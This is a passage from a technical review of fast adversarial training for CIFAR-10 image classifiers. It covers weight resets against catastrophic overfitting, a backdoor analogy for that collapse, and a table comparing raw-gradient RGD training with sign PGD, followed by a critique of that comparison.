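His remedy resets the weights to their moving average when accuracy under PGD drops on 1,000 held-out images. He applied it to a one-step method that still takes sign steps but penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. With resets, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45%, whereas half of the runs without resets collapsed. The resets don't work for plain FGSM training, where the moving average eventually drifts too, and they require a multi-step attack to detect the collapse.

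*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images that later triggers a particular answer. FGSM changes could act as such a trigger because the attack computes them from the correct label, as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found. The benchmark result for LIET, a method that removes label information from training, offers some support. LIET reached 49.99% under AutoAttack, one of the best results for a one-step method. But it also penalises differences in the network's outputs, so the result can't be attributed to removing label information alone.

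### Training with raw gradients

Multi-step training can also use a gradient mapping other than the sign. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with sign PGD and with RGD, their attack that uses the raw gradient and keeps an unclipped running total. They tested both sets of networks with 10-step PGD.

| Network and training steps | Clean, PGD | Clean, RGD | Robust, PGD | Robust, RGD |
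|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 5 | 84.41% | 76.35% | 29.32% | 44.67% |
| ResNet, 10 | 79.41% | 78.35% | 38.15% | 47.16% |
| WideResNet, 5 | 89.83% | 86.17% | 37.86% | 52.15% |
| WideResNet, 10 | 80.53% | 86.04% | 48.33% | 52.19% |
| Simple convolutional network, 5 | 86.85% | 82.72% | 26.00% | 42.76% |
| Simple convolutional network, 10 | 82.10% | 82.63% | 41.35% | 43.03% |

RGD produced the more robust network in every comparison, and it also improved clean accuracy on the 10-step WideResNet. Its robustness advantage was largest with five training steps, which fits the earlier finding that RGD helps most in short attacks.

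Ten-step PGD is a weak test, though, compared with the usual AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM and SSAT were 1.2 points apart under 10-step PGD, at 53.64% and 52.40%, but 9.4 points apart under AutoAttack. A change of that size between tests could erase or reverse RGD's 3.9-point lead on the 10-step WideResNet.

The results for sign PGD also look unusually low. In Wong's experiments, a ResNet-18 variant trained with seven-step PGD reached 50.69% under a much stronger test, while Yang's ResNet reached 29.32% with five steps and 38.15% with ten. When Yang's group attacked already trained CIFAR-10 models at the same ε, RGD beat sign PGD by an average of only 0.15 points. A 15-point advantage in training would be surprising given such a small advantage in the attack. A poorly chosen step size or schedule for sign PGD more likely explains at least part of the gap. Retraining both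 versions with separately tuned step sizes and testing them with AutoAttack would show how much of RGD's lead remains.
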